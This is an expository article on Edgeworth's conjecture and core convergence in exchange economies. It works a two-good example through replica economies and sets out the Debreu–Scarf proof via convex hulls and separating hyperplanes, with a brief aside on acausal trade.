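# Core convergence and the Edgeworth conjecture: do many traders lead to market prices?

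## What does it mean for trade to end at market prices rather than a negotiated split?

When two people bargain over a swap, many different deals would leave both better off, and their possessions and preferences alone do not determine which one they reach. The Edgeworth conjecture, which the economist Francis Ysidro Edgeworth put forward in *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), is that this range of possible deals shrinks as more traders join, and that among very many traders only the terms that market prices would give remain. Gérard Debreu and Herbert Scarf proved a general version in 1963 for economies with many copies of each trader, and Aumann (1964), in *Markets with a Continuum of Traders*, proved one for an idealised economy in which each trader is a single point on a line. Economists call this shrinking "core convergence", after the core, which is the set of deals that no group of traders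 can improve on by trading among themselves.

### One apple and one nut

An exchange economy is a set of traders who each have preferences and an initial stock of goods, and who can swap goods but not produce them. In the smallest interesting case, trader A owns one apple, trader B owns one nut, and both goods can be cut into pieces of any size. Both traders get utility √(xy) from having x apples and y nuts, where a higher utility means an outcome the trader prefers. Under this formula, each good is worthless without some of the other, so both traders have a reason to trade.

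A trader's endowment is what that trader holds before any trade. With bundles written as (apples, nuts), A's endowment is (1, 0) and B's is (0, 1), and each trader starts with utility zero. An allocation is a division of the total stock among the traders, so if A ends up with (x, y), B has the remainder, (1 − x, 1 − y).

An allocation is Pareto optimal if no other allocation would help one trader without hurting another. Suppose A and B swap a quarter of the apple for a quarter of the nut. A then holds (3/4, 1/4), B holds (1/4, 3/4), and each has utility √(3/16), about 0.43. Half of each good would give each of them 0.5, so the quarter swap is not Pareto optimal. In general, √(xy) is at most the average of x and y, and equals it only when x = y. If A holds (x, y), the two utilities therefore add up to at most (x + y)/2 + (2 − x − y)/2 = 1, and they reach 1 only when x = y. Every efficient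 split thus gives A the bundle (t, t) and B the bundle (1 − t, 1 − t), with t between 0 and 1. A's utility is then t and B's is 1 − t, so moving from one efficient split to another helps one trader exactly as much as it hurts the other.

A competitive equilibrium, also called a Walrasian equilibrium, consists of prices and an allocation such that everyone gets the best bundle they can afford and supply equals demand. Let a nut cost 1 and an apple cost p, so A's income from selling the apple is p and B's income from selling the nut is 1. With utility √(xy), a trader does best by spending half of this income on each good, because the product of two sums of money with a fixed total is largest when they are equal. So A keeps half the apple whatever the price, and B spends 1/2 on apples, which buys 1/(2p) of an apple. Demand matches the single apple when 1/2 + 1/(2p) = 1, which gives p = 1. Each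 trader ends up with half of each good, so t = 1/2.

Every efficient split implies a rate of exchange, since A gives up 1 − t apples and receives t nuts. Only at t = 1/2 would both traders choose to trade exactly those amounts at the implied rate.

| Split | A gives (apples) | A receives (nuts) | Nuts per apple | Apples A would sell at that rate | Apples B would buy at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
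| t = 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 3/2 |
| t = 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| t = 3/4 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| t = 9/10 | 1/10 | 9/10 | 9 | 1/2 | 1/18 |

At t = 3/4, B pays three nuts per apple and ends up with utility 0.25. If B could buy any amount at that rate, B would take only a sixth of the apple, keep half the nut, and have utility of about 0.29. B accepts the worse package because A offers it only as a whole and nobody else has an apple. In this sense, t = 3/4 is a negotiated split and t = 1/2 is a market outcome. Edgeworth drew the same distinction. Under perfect competition, each dealer trades exactly as much as he wants at the going rate, while under imperfect competition he may trade more or less than that.

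The remaining terms concern what groups can do for themselves. A coalition is any group of traders that could trade among themselves, including a single trader or everybody. A coalition blocks an allocation if its members, using only their own endowments, can all do better. The core is the set of allocations that no coalition can block. As Border (2006), in *Core of a replica economy*, writes the condition, a coalition S blocks the allocation (x₁, …, xₘ) if there are bundles yᵢ for its members such that

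Σ yᵢ = Σ ωᵢ (both sums over the members of S), and each member i prefers yᵢ to xᵢ,

where ωᵢ is the endowment of trader i. The apple and nut economy has only three coalitions to check. A alone has an apple and utility zero, which is no better than any split. The same goes for B alone with the nut. A and B together cannot both improve on an efficient split, and they can both improve on any other. So the core contains every t from 0 to 1, even the extremes at which one trader takes both goods and the other is merely no worse off than before. Some authors let a coalition block when one member gains and none loses; the core of this economy is the same on that definition.

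The core is this wide because neither trader can do anything useful alone. Boyd's lecture notes *The Edgeworth Conjecture* (2022) contain an example with the same square-root utility in which the traders start with (2.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 2.5). Each can reach utility √1.25, about 1.12, without trading, and will refuse anything less. A trader's share in the core must then lie between about 1.12 and 1.88 of the three units of each good. Competitive equilibrium gives each trader 1.5. Better fallback positions narrow the range of deals here, but many divisions remain possible.

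### Edgeworth's claim of 1881

Edgeworth's own example was Robinson Crusoe hiring Friday. Crusoe offers wages, Friday offers labour, and any pair of amounts is a possible contract. Most contracts could be changed in some way that both men want. Edgeworth called a contract a settlement when no such change remains, and he called the line of all settlements the contract curve. On his diagram, the curve runs through the points where one of Crusoe's indifference curves (a line joining contracts he finds equally good) touches one of Friday's without crossing it.

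In symbols, let one party give an amount x and the other an amount y, and let P and Π be their utilities. A point on the contract curve must satisfy

(∂P/∂x)(∂Π/∂y) − (∂P/∂y)(∂Π/∂x) = 0.

For the apple and the nut, P = √((1 − x)y) and Π = √(x(1 − y)), and the equation reduces to x + y = 1. A gives away x apples and keeps 1 − x = y, the same as the amount of nuts A receives, so A again has the bundle (t, t), with t = y. Modern economists usually call the whole line of efficient points the "contract curve" and the part that both traders would accept the "core". Here the two coincide because both traders start with zero utility.

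Edgeworth argued that "contract without competition is indeterminate", so theory alone cannot predict which point the two traders will reach. Crusoe wants to move along the curve in one direction and Friday in the other, and although both prefer every point between the limits to no deal, neither has a reason to give way. Edgeworth expected deadlock, and thought that if anything settled the matter, it would be deception and stubborn haggling. William Stanley Jevons's *Theory of Political Economy* had treated exchange between two parties as having one definite ratio. Edgeworth replied that Jevons's equations describe a typical pair inside a market, and that an isolated pair has no such definite ratio.

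Edgeworth modeled competition through a process he called recontracting, in which contracts are provisional. For example, an auctioneer who has agreed to sell to one bidder can drop that agreement when a higher bid comes in, without the first bidder's permission. A settlement is final if nobody in the field of competition (everyone willing and able to deal in the goods in question) can upset it in this way. Contract is indeterminate when there are indefinitely many final settlements.

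Recontracting is narrower than everyday bargaining. Gonçalo Fonseca's *Indeterminacy of Contract*, an essay on the history of economic thought on HET Website, explains that a trader may leave a proposed deal only for an actual alternative, such as keeping the endowment or trading with someone else. Refusing in the hope of a better offer does not count. B cannot escape t = 9/10 by holding out, since B's only alternative is an uneaten nut. A third trader adds a new alternative. If Crusoe proposes terms to Friday and a third man, those two may do better by trading with each other and leaving Crusoe out. Crusoe might then lure one of them back, so the threat need not be fully credible, but the definition of the core ignores such replies. The mathematical economist Werner Hildenbrand preferred to say that a coalition "improves upon" an allocation, because the core concerns what a group can do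 for itself and not what it can do to others. Fonseca keeps "blocks" because the coalition's trade is normally a threat that nobody has to carry out.

Edgeworth saw two ways out of indeterminacy, competition and ethical motives. On the ethical side, he suggested that weary bargainers might accept an arbitrator who picks the point on the contract curve with the greatest total utility. But that point depends on how utility is scaled. In the apple and nut economy, total utility is 1 at every t, so the rule doesn't single out a point. If each trader's utility were replaced by its square root, every preference would stay the same, but the total would peak at t = 1/2. The choice of scale doesn't affect the core or the competitive equilibrium, because they depend only on how traders rank bundles. In a footnote, Edgeworth adds that traders with some sympathy for each other would face the same contract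 curve between narrower limits.

Edgeworth's larger claim was that contract is perfectly determinate under perfect competition and becomes more indeterminate as competition becomes less perfect. Perfect competition meant, among other things, that each trader can deal with any of an indefinite number of others without a third party's consent. He argued that as identical traders are added to each side of the market, the ends of the contract curve drop out of the set of final settlements, until in the limit only the market outcome is left.

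Although the result is called a conjecture, Edgeworth offered a proof for two goods and two types of trader, as Lopes and Turchick note. A proof for many goods and many types came some eighty years later. Edgeworth conceded in a footnote that he had not fully set out the mathematics, but HET Website's *Edgeworth's Conjecture* quotes Hildenbrand's 1993 judgement that the arguments satisfy today's standard of rigour.

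### Why the core contains no prices

The definition of blocking uses only endowments, preferences and sums of goods, with no prices, budgets or markets. Edgeworth intended this, because he wanted to derive a uniform price without assuming one. Walras had described a market where prices are announced and then revised until everyone's offers to buy and sell match. Edgeworth regarded this as one way of reaching equilibrium, and thought direct haggling more fundamental. In an 1884 article, he contrasted his method of deriving price from the behavior of self-interested individuals with that of Jevons, who began from the fact of price.

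Without this separation the conjecture would be close to circular, because traders who already faced a common price and took it as given would unsurprisingly trade at it. Price-taking is also hard to justify when there are few traders. In the two-trader economy, A is the only seller of apples and has no reason to take p = 1 as given when holding out for p = 3 might work. Aumann argued more generally that competitive equilibrium makes economic sense only under perfect competition, whereas the core is a valid notion even for markets of two or three traders. The core can therefore describe both small and large economies, which lets us use it to study what changes as the economy grows.

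Like the core, Pareto optimality is defined without prices, but it is a much weaker condition. It requires only that the whole group cannot improve on an allocation, so giving everything to one person can be Pareto optimal whatever the others brought to the market. The core also requires that no smaller group can do better using what its members owned at the start, so initial ownership matters.

### Market outcomes always lie in the core

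Every competitive equilibrium is in the core, for any number of traders. In a competitive equilibrium with prices p, trader i ends up with the bundle xᵢ, and a bundle z costs p·z. Suppose that some coalition S could block this outcome by giving each member i a bundle yᵢ.

1. Each member prefers yᵢ to xᵢ. But xᵢ was the best bundle that the member could afford, so yᵢ must cost more than the member's endowment is worth: p·yᵢ > p·ωᵢ.
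2. Adding up over the coalition, the new bundles together cost more than the members' endowments together are worth.
3. The coalition has only its own endowments to share out, so the new bundles add up to exactly those endowments, and must cost exactly the same.

Steps 2 and 3 contradict each other, so no coalition can block. Border proves the result this way, and the same argument works in Aumann's model with integrals in place of sums. In the apple and nut example, A and B could block together only if each got a bundle worth more than 1 at prices of one to one, but the whole stock is worth 2.

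Not every core allocation is a competitive equilibrium. The split t = 3/4 is in the core, but no prices support it, because at three nuts per apple B wants less apple than B gets. In the two-trader economy, every split from t = 0 to t = 1 is in the core, but only one is a competitive equilibrium. Edgeworth's claim is that the core shrinks to the competitive equilibrium as the number of traders grows. The argument above already guarantees that the market outcome stays in the core however many traders there are, so it remains to prove that every other allocation eventually leaves the core.

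### Trade between parties who never meet

Edgeworth supposed that his traders could all talk to one another, as if they stood at one point or had telephones. Acausal trade drops that assumption. It is cooperation between parties who cannot interact, each acting on a prediction of what the other does. Imagine two agents in regions so far apart that no signal will ever pass between them. One controls land where forests grow easily but cares mostly that libraries exist, wherever they are. The other can easily build libraries but cares mostly about forests. Each could serve the other's aims while giving up little of its own. Neither can send an offer, check on the other or punish a cheat. But if each can reason accurately about how the other decides, an agent that would back out gets nothing in return, because the other has foreseen it. Both may therefore do best by cooperating. Stuart Armstrong's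 *Acausal trade* (2017) contains a simple model of this kind, in which agents in separate rooms can act only in their own room, are unsure whether the others exist, and may accept a loss by their own values to produce a gain by another's.

Armstrong deliberately set aside how such parties would divide the gains from trade and counted a one-for-one exchange of benefits as fair. That leaves open the question Edgeworth asked about Crusoe and Friday. Two acausal traders face a range of mutually beneficial terms, much like the values of t between 0 and 1, and each would like its own best terms to be the ones the other expects. They could use a rule such as the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the parties' gains over what they get without agreement, but both would have to settle on the same rule without discussing it. In Edgeworth's account, competition among very many traders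 fixes the terms, so no bargaining rule is needed. But this depends on traders being able to drop one partner for another. It is unclear whether something like market prices would fix the terms among very many parties who can never contact each other, or whether the terms would still depend on a bargain.

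## Why does adding traders rule out more and more bargains?

With one apple owner and one nut owner, even t = 9/10 is in the core. With two of each, it no longer is, because both nut owners can deal with one apple owner and leave the other out.

### Two apple owners and two nut owners

Two traders are of the same type if they have the same preferences and endowment. An r-fold replica economy is an economy copied r times, so it has r traders of each type. The apple and nut economy has two types, and its two-fold replica has four traders, A₁, A₂, B₁ and B₂, who together own two apples and two nuts.

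Copying the traders does not change the market outcome. There is still one nut for every apple, so the equilibrium price is still one nut per apple and everyone still ends up with half of each good. Any change in the core therefore comes only from the number of traders. According to HET Website, adding newcomers with different tastes would create a different economy with different possible outcomes, making it much harder to tell whether the core had shrunk.

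Suppose someone proposes t = 9/10 for everybody, so each apple owner gets nine tenths of an apple and of a nut, and each nut owner gets one tenth of each. A₁, B₁ and B₂ can make a separate deal. Together they own one apple and two nuts, and they could give 70% of this pool to A₁ and 15% to each nut owner.

| Trader | Bundle at t = 9/10 | Utility | Bundle in the separate deal | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
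| A₁ | (0.9, 0.9) | 0.90 | (0.70, 1.40) | 0.99 |
| B₁ | (0.1, 0.1) | 0.10 | (0.15, 0.30) | 0.21 |
| B₂ | (0.1, 0.1) | 0.10 | (0.15, 0.30) | 0.21 |
| A₂ | (0.9, 0.9) | 0.90 | (1, 0) | 0 |

A₁, B₁ and B₂ all gain, so they block t = 9/10. They lose A₂'s apple but keep the nine tenths of an apple and nine tenths of a nut that A₂ would have received, which are worth more to them.

An isolated pair cannot block a split, because a nut owner who drops the only apple owner has nobody left to trade with. A pair inside the larger economy cannot block one either. A₁ and B₁ can reach a total utility of 1 by trading with each other, but they already get t and 1 − t, which add up to 1, so one could gain only if the other lost. A coalition therefore needs unequal numbers of the two types to block a split.

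The four traders could also agree on a deal that treats identical people differently. If A₁ and B₁ get utilities of 0.7 and 0.3, while A₂ and B₂ get 0.6 and 0.4, then A₂ and B₁ have only 0.9 between them and could reach 1 by trading together. Edgeworth wrote that two such traders would "rush together, leaving their partners in the lurch". The same argument rules out any unequal treatment in this economy. The average utilities of apple owners and nut owners can't add up to more than 1, so if treatment within a type is unequal, the worst-off apple owner and the worst-off nut owner have less than 1 between them. Every core allocation therefore gives all traders of a type the same utility, and a single number t still describes it. Equal treatment within a type also holds under fairly general assumptions.

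### The core with r traders of each type

Take a coalition of a apple owners and b nut owners, who own a apples and b nuts. If member i receives a fraction sᵢ of this pool, that member holds (sᵢa, sᵢb) and has utility sᵢ√(ab). The fractions add up to 1, so the utilities add up to √(ab), and the members can divide this total however they like by choosing the fractions. No other way of sharing the goods gives a higher total, because the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies that

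Σ √(xᵢyᵢ) ≤ √(Σxᵢ · Σyᵢ) = √(ab).

Under the split t, the same people have a total utility of at + b(1 − t). The coalition can therefore make all its members better off exactly when

√(ab) > at + b(1 − t).

To find which splits a given coalition blocks, divide both sides by a and write q for √(b/a). The condition becomes q > t + q²(1 − t), which rearranges to t(q² − 1) > q(q − 1). If nut owners outnumber apple owners, q is greater than 1, and dividing both sides by q − 1 gives

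t > q/(q + 1) = 1/(1 + √(a/b)).

So a coalition with more nut owners than apple owners blocks every split above 1/(1 + √(a/b)). With equal numbers of each, both sides of the original condition equal a, and the coalition blocks nothing. If apple owners outnumber nut owners, it blocks only splits below 1/2.

The closer a/b is to 1, the lower the threshold and the more splits the coalition blocks. With r traders of each type, the largest possible value of a/b below 1 is (r − 1)/r. The best coalition against splits above 1/2 thus has r − 1 apple owners and all r nut owners, which is everyone except one apple owner. A split can be in the core only if

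t ≤ 1/(1 + √((r − 1)/r)).

By symmetry, the lower limit is 1 minus this number.

| Traders of each type (r) | Coalition that sets the upper limit | Lower limit of t | Upper limit of t | Upper limit minus 1/2 | 1/(8r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 nut owner alone | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 1 apple owner, 2 nut owners | 0.414 | 0.586 | 0.086 | 0.063 |
| 3 | 2 apple owners, 3 nut owners | 0.449 | 0.551 | 0.051 | 0.042 |
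| 10 | 9 apple owners, 10 nut owners | 0.487 | 0.513 | 0.0132 | 0.0125 |
| 100 | 99 apple owners, 100 nut owners | 0.4987 | 0.5013 | 0.00126 | 0.00125 |

The first added pair has by far the largest effect, cutting the range of t from the whole interval between 0 and 1 to one about 0.17 wide. Any coalition that can form in a small replica can also form in a larger one, so a split that drops out of the core never comes back.

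The last column is an approximation for large r. Write s for √((r − 1)/r), so that 1 − s² = 1/r. Then

1/(1 + s) − 1/2 = (1 − s)/(2(1 + s)) = (1 − s²)/(2(1 + s)²) = 1/(2r(1 + s)²).

As r grows, s approaches 1 and the gap approaches 1/(8r). Doubling the number of traders roughly halves the range, but the range stays wider than zero for every finite r.

Boyd's *The Edgeworth Conjecture* shows the same pattern in an economy with the same square-root utility but starting bundles of (2, 1) and (1, 2). An isolated trader can reach a utility of √2, about 1.414, and the market outcome gives 1.5. With two traders of each type, coalitions that include one more trader of one type than of the other raise the lowest utility a trader can get in the core to 1.472. This minimum rises to 1.483 with three of each type and 1.491 with five. With r traders of each type, the gap between the minimum and the market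 utility is about 1/(24r) for large r. The core is narrower from the start because everyone already owns some of both goods, but it again shrinks in proportion to 1/r.

### Why everyone else can do without an overpaid trader

The upper limit on t can also be written as r − √(r(r − 1)), which is the amount of utility that one apple owner adds to the total. All 2r traders together can reach a total utility of r, and without one apple owner the others can reach √(r(r − 1)). If an apple owner receives more than they add, the others do better by trading only among themselves.

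With one trader of each type, the apple owner adds 1 to total utility, because a nut owner without an apple has utility zero. With two of each type, an apple owner adds only 0.586, because the other three still have an apple to share. As r grows, one apple more or less hardly changes the ratio of apples to nuts, and an apple owner's contribution falls towards 1/2, which is also the utility each trader gets at market prices.

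The blocking coalition is nearly balanced because apples become more valuable to the group as apple owners leave. With three traders of each type, excluding one apple owner lowers the best total for the rest from 3 to √6, a loss of 0.55. Excluding a second lowers it to √3, a further loss of 0.72, and excluding the third lowers it to zero, a further loss of 1.73. At t = 0.6, each exclusion frees the 0.6 that the apple owner would have received, so the others gain from excluding one apple owner but lose from excluding a second. Two apple owners and three nut owners can reach 2.45, compared with 2.4 under the split. One apple owner and three nut owners can reach only 1.73, less than the 1.8 they get under the split.

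Small markets allow only coarse adjustments of this kind. With two traders of each type, no coalition can block t = 0.56, because one apple owner and two nut owners could reach only 1.414 together, less than the 1.44 they have. Adding a third pair allows a coalition of two apple owners and three nut owners, who can reach 2.449 together, more than the 2.44 they have, so t = 0.56 drops out of the core.

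Rates of exchange also show why only t = 1/2 survives. At t = 3/4, the apple owner sells the nut owner a quarter of an apple at a rate of three nuts per apple. At that rate, the apple owner would rather sell half an apple and the nut owner would rather buy a sixth. A group with three nut owners for every apple owner can keep the rate and change the quantities. Each apple owner sells a sixth of an apple to each of three nut owners, so everybody trades exactly as much as they want. The apple owner's utility rises from 0.75 to 0.87, and each nut owner's rises from 0.25 to 0.29.

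For a general t, the matching ratio of nut owners to apple owners is t to 1 − t. A coalition in this ratio can reach an average utility of √(t(1 − t)) per member, compared with 2t(1 − t) under the split. The first number is larger whenever t(1 − t) is less than 1/4, which is true of every t except 1/2. For t = 0.51, this coalition has 49 apple owners and 51 nut owners, so 51 traders of each type are enough to rule the split out. Even 14 of each type are enough, because 13 apple owners and 14 nut owners can block it. At t = 1/2, everyone trades the amount they want at the going rate, and no coalition can make all its members better off, whatever its proportions.

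### Edgeworth's argument from added competitors

In *Mathematical Psychics*, Edgeworth started with one X and one Y, then added a second X and a second Y with the same tastes. He placed all four at the end of the contract curve that most favours the Ys. One Y can then make a new contract with both Xs that is better for all three. In the apple and nut example at t = 3/4, A₁ still sells a quarter of an apple for three quarters of a nut, but B₁ and B₂ split the deal. Each buys an eighth of an apple for three eighths of a nut, which raises each one's utility from 0.25 to 0.28. A₁ is no worse off, and slightly better terms for A₁ would let all three gain.

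On Edgeworth's diagram, these smaller trades lie on the straight line from the point of no trade to the proposed settlement, because moving along that line changes the quantities traded but not the rate of exchange. For settlements near the ends of the contract curve, the indifference curves bend so that the Xs prefer some points on this line to the settlement.

In Edgeworth's account, the Y left without a deal then bids to get back in, and the bidding moves everyone to a new point on the contract curve that is at least as good for the Xs as the three-way deal was. The Ys lose part of their original advantage. This repeats until no such three-way deal is possible, and a parallel argument starts from the end of the curve that favours the Xs. The core, by contrast, involves no sequence of bids. *Perfect Competition or the Core* (Vind, 1993) restates Edgeworth's ideas of final settlement and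 competition in modern terms and compares them with the core as a separate, later concept.

With N traders on each side, a coalition of N Xs and N − 1 Ys can give each X (N − 1)/N of the original trade. Creedy (1979), in *Edgeworth's Contribution to the Theory of Exchange*, notes that this fraction rises from 0.9 to 0.95 and then to 0.975 as N goes from 10 to 20 to 40. The Xs in a larger market can therefore reduce their trade by smaller amounts.

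Creedy's diagram and the similar one on HET Website put the new end of the core where the Xs stop gaining from scaled-down trades of this kind. In the apple and nut economy, that end is too far in the Ys' favor. With two traders of each type, dividing A₁'s original deal between two nut owners blocks only splits above 2/3, while the core ends at 0.586. (With r of each type, this method blocks splits above r/(2r − 1), and the gap from 1/2 is about 1/(4r), twice the true one.) The core is smaller because A₁ can also change the total amount traded. At t = 0.6, the rate is 1.5 nuts per apple and each apple owner sells two fifths of an apple. If A₁ instead sells four sevenths at the same rate, half to each nut owner, A₁'s utility rises from 0.6 to 0.606 and each nut owner's rises from 0.4 to 0.404.

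Edgeworth's own stopping rule allows for this. He looked for the point on the contract curve where the best deal of this kind, at the same rate of exchange, leaves a Y exactly as well off as before. In the apple and nut example, this gives the exact limits, 0.586 with two traders of each type and 0.551 with three.

For very large numbers, Edgeworth reasoned that the coalition's trade differs from the original one only by a tiny proportion. If a trader gives x, receives y and has utility P, indifference to a tiny proportional change in the trade means that

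x(∂P/∂x) + y(∂P/∂y) = 0.

This equation means that trading slightly more or less at the same rate would make no difference to the trader, who is therefore trading exactly the amount they would choose at that rate. For an apple owner at split t, x is 1 − t, y is t, and the two derivatives are −1/2 and 1/2, so the equation reduces to t = 1/2. Edgeworth noted that this condition and its counterpart for the other side correspond to Jevons's equations of exchange. According to HET Website, Edgeworth's traders never become price-takers, and he claimed only that their bargaining ends where price-taking would have ended. In 1884, he compared the two sides of a market to two groups of particles whose equilibrium is indeterminate when the number of particles is finite and determinate in the limit.

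Edgeworth also considered a large market in which each trader can deal with only n others at a time. He concluded that the terms are as indeterminate as in a market with n traders on each side. With n = 2, the range in the apple and nut economy would stay between 0.414 and 0.586 however many people took part. His conclusion seems too pessimistic if deals can overlap. A₁ could trade with B₁ and B₂ while A₂ trades with B₂ and B₃. Nobody has more than two partners, yet the five traders form the coalition that blocks every split above 0.551, and longer chains would narrow the range further. A cap on coalition size would have the effect Edgeworth described. For example, if no group of more than three could form, a market of thousands would have the same core as a market of four.

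Edgeworth assumed identical copies of each trader for convenience, but he thought the argument would also work for traders who differ. He sketched a case with two slightly different Xs and two slightly different Ys. The contract curve then becomes four nearby lines, and competition confines the settlements to a neighbourhood instead of a single stretch of curve.

For m Xs and n Ys, there are 2m + 2n quantities to determine, two for each trader, and Edgeworth's method gives the same number of equations. These require each trader to be on their own demand curve, the rate of exchange to be uniform, and total supply to equal total demand. Having as many equations as unknowns does not guarantee a single solution, but Edgeworth assumed that the competitive equilibrium is unique. Some economies have several, and all of them stay in the core however many traders are added, so in general the core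 can shrink only to the whole set of competitive equilibria.

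## How is the replica theorem proved, and which assumptions does it need?

The limits on t in the apple and nut economy came from adding up utilities, which works only because of the special formula √(xy). Debreu and Scarf's theorem of 1963 covers any finite number of goods and types, and needs no particular formula. Debreu (1975), in *Four Aspects of the Mathematical Theory of Economic Equilibrium*, called the conditions of Edgeworth's own proof "very special", and the 1963 conditions are much broader. They apply to an exchange economy in which every type of trader satisfies the following:

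- Preferences are continuous. If a trader prefers one bundle to another, a small enough change in either bundle does not reverse the ranking.
- Preferences are strictly convex. A mixture of two different bundles is better than the worse of the two, and better than both if the trader ranks them equally.
- Preferences are insatiable. For every bundle there is a better one.
- The endowment contains a positive amount of every good.

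Let (x̄₁, …, x̄ₘ) be an allocation that gives every trader of type i the bundle x̄ᵢ. The theorem is that if this allocation is in the core of the r-fold replica for every r, then there are prices that make it a competitive equilibrium. The converse is the earlier result that competitive equilibria always lie in the core. Economists call an allocation that stays in the core of every replica an Edgeworth equilibrium, so together the two results show that Edgeworth equilibria and competitive equilibria are the same allocations.

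The apple and nut economy does not meet all four conditions, since nobody starts with both goods, but its core still shrinks to the market outcome. The conditions are therefore sufficient but not necessary. The proof below follows Border and Starr (2010), in *Lecture Notes for February 22*. Like theirs, it assumes that more goods are always better, which is somewhat stronger than insatiability and shortens the argument.

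### Equal treatment

The first step is to show that traders of the same type get the same bundle in the core. Suppose an allocation of the r-fold replica gives different bundles to some traders of the same type. From each type, pick the trader who is worst off by that type's preferences, breaking ties arbitrarily. These m traders form a coalition, and each receives the average of the r bundles that their type got.

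The coalition has enough goods to give each member the average bundle of its type. All the bundles in the replica add up to r times the endowments of one trader of each type, so the averages add up to exactly what the coalition owns. By strict convexity, a type's average bundle is better than its worst one whenever the bundles within that type differ. If all traders of a type received the same bundle, that type's member gains nothing from the average. But a member who does gain can give up a small enough amount of some good to remain better off, and divide it among the others. Everyone in the coalition then gains, so the coalition blocks the allocation.

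In the apple and nut economy, A₂ and B₁ formed a coalition of this kind when each was the worse off of their type.

Equal treatment means that a list of m bundles describes any core allocation, however many traders there are. Without it, the core of a larger replica would consist of longer lists, and we could not compare it directly with the core of a smaller one.

### The trades that each type would prefer

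A net trade is the difference between the bundle a trader ends up with and the trader's endowment. An apple owner who sells a quarter of an apple for three quarters of a nut makes the net trade (−1/4, 3/4). For a proposed allocation, let Γᵢ be the set of all net trades that would leave a trader of type i better off than x̄ᵢ:

Γᵢ = {z : type i prefers ωᵢ + z to x̄ᵢ}.

Then let Γ be the convex hull of all these sets together, meaning every weighted average of trades taken from them:

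Γ = {Σ aᵢzᵢ : zᵢ is in Γᵢ, aᵢ ≥ 0, Σ aᵢ = 1}.

The weights aᵢ represent the proportions of the types in a coalition. If a weighted average of preferred trades is zero, a coalition with those proportions could carry out the trades among its members, since whatever some members receive comes from the others.

Take the split t = 3/4. At three nuts per apple, an apple owner would gain by making the net trade (−1/2, 3/2), and a nut owner would gain by making the net trade (1/6, −1/2). With weights of 1/4 and 3/4, the average is

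1/4 × (−1/2, 3/2) + 3/4 × (1/6, −1/2) = (0, 0).

So zero is in Γ, and the weights match the coalition of one apple owner and three nut owners that blocked this split earlier.

### Why zero cannot be in the hull

The central step is to show that zero is outside Γ for any allocation that survives in every replica. The difficulty is that the weights may be irrational, and no finite group can have irrational proportions. At t = √2/2, or about 0.707, the balanced weights are about 0.293 for apple owners and 0.707 for nut owners, which would require 1 + √2 (about 2.414) nut owners for each apple owner.

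Starr handles this by rounding. Suppose that Σ aᵢzᵢ = 0 for some preferred trades zᵢ. Choose a large whole number k and form a coalition with ⌈kaᵢ⌉ members of each type that has positive weight, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. There are now slightly too many members of most types, so each one makes a slightly smaller trade, and a member of type i ends up with

ωᵢ + (kaᵢ/⌈kaᵢ⌉) zᵢ.

The trades still balance, because the total is Σ ⌈kaᵢ⌉ × (kaᵢ/⌈kaᵢ⌉) zᵢ = k Σ aᵢzᵢ = 0. As k grows, kaᵢ/⌈kaᵢ⌉ approaches 1, so the reduced trade approaches zᵢ. By continuity, every member still prefers the result of the reduced trade to x̄ᵢ once k is large enough. The coalition is finite, so it fits inside some replica and blocks the allocation there. This contradicts the assumption that the allocation is in the core of every replica.

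At t = √2/2, the rate of exchange is 2.414 nuts per apple. At that rate, an apple owner would like to sell half an apple and a nut owner would like to spend half a nut.

| k | Apple owners | Nut owners | Apple owner's utility (0.707 under the split) | Nut owner's utility (0.293 under the split) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.549 | 0.308 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.707 | 0.308 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 0.771 | 0.308 |

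With k = 2, the apple owner makes exactly the original trade and gains nothing. With k = 3, all four traders gain. The method shows that some finite coalition can block, but it doesn't find the smallest economy in which one can. One apple owner and two nut owners can already block every split above 0.586 if they also adjust the rate.

Border handles the irrational weights differently. If zero were in Γ, some weighted average of preferred trades would also leave a little of every good unused. Changing the weights slightly can make them all fractions and still leave something over, which the coalition divides among its members. They prefer the result because they prefer more to less.

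### Reading prices off a dividing line

Γ is convex and does not contain zero, so by the separating hyperplane theorem, a standard result in geometry, all of Γ lies on one side of some flat surface through zero (a line, if there are two goods). There is therefore a list of numbers p, not all zero, such that p·z ≥ 0 for every z in Γ. These numbers are the prices, and p·z is the net cost of the trade z, which is the value of what the trader receives minus the value of what the trader gives. At these prices, no trader can make a preferred trade with a negative net cost. None of the prices can be negative, because traders prefer more to less.

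At t = 1/2, an apple owner prefers the net trade (z₁, z₂) if (1 + z₁)z₂ > 1/4. The average of two positive numbers is at least the square root of their product, so 1 + z₁ + z₂ > 1, and hence z₁ + z₂ > 0. The same is true for the nut owner. Every preferred trade therefore lies on one side of the line z₁ + z₂ = 0, which corresponds to the market price of one nut per apple.

The hull matters because a single list of prices has to work for all types. At t = 3/4, if traders could exchange any amount at a fixed price, apple owners would do no better than the split only if an apple cost at most 2.25 nuts, and nut owners would do no better only if it cost at least 4. Each type's set of preferred trades has its own suitable dividing lines, but no line works for both. For a general t, the two limits are 4t² and 1/(4(1 − t)²), which are compatible only at t = 1/2.

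The argument resembles the proof of the second welfare theorem, under which, in similar conditions, any Pareto optimal allocation can be a competitive equilibrium after a suitable redistribution of endowments. That proof also uses a dividing surface, but it depends only on the total stock of goods, not on who owned what. For example, prices of one to one support t = 3/4 if the apple owner first receives extra income, because the apple owner's bundle is worth 1.5 at those prices and the apple only 1. The core theorem starts from trades out of each person's own endowment, so its prices must also let each trader afford their bundle without such a transfer.

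### Everyone on budget, with nothing better within reach

The proof must still show that each trader spends exactly what their endowment is worth and that no affordable bundle is better than x̄ᵢ.

1. Any bundle that type i prefers to x̄ᵢ costs at least p·ωᵢ. There are preferred bundles as close as we like to x̄ᵢ, since a little more of everything is better. So x̄ᵢ itself must cost at least p·ωᵢ.
2. The bundles x̄ᵢ add up to the endowments, so their total cost equals the total value of the endowments. If no type spends less than its endowment is worth, none can spend more, and p·x̄ᵢ = p·ωᵢ for every type.
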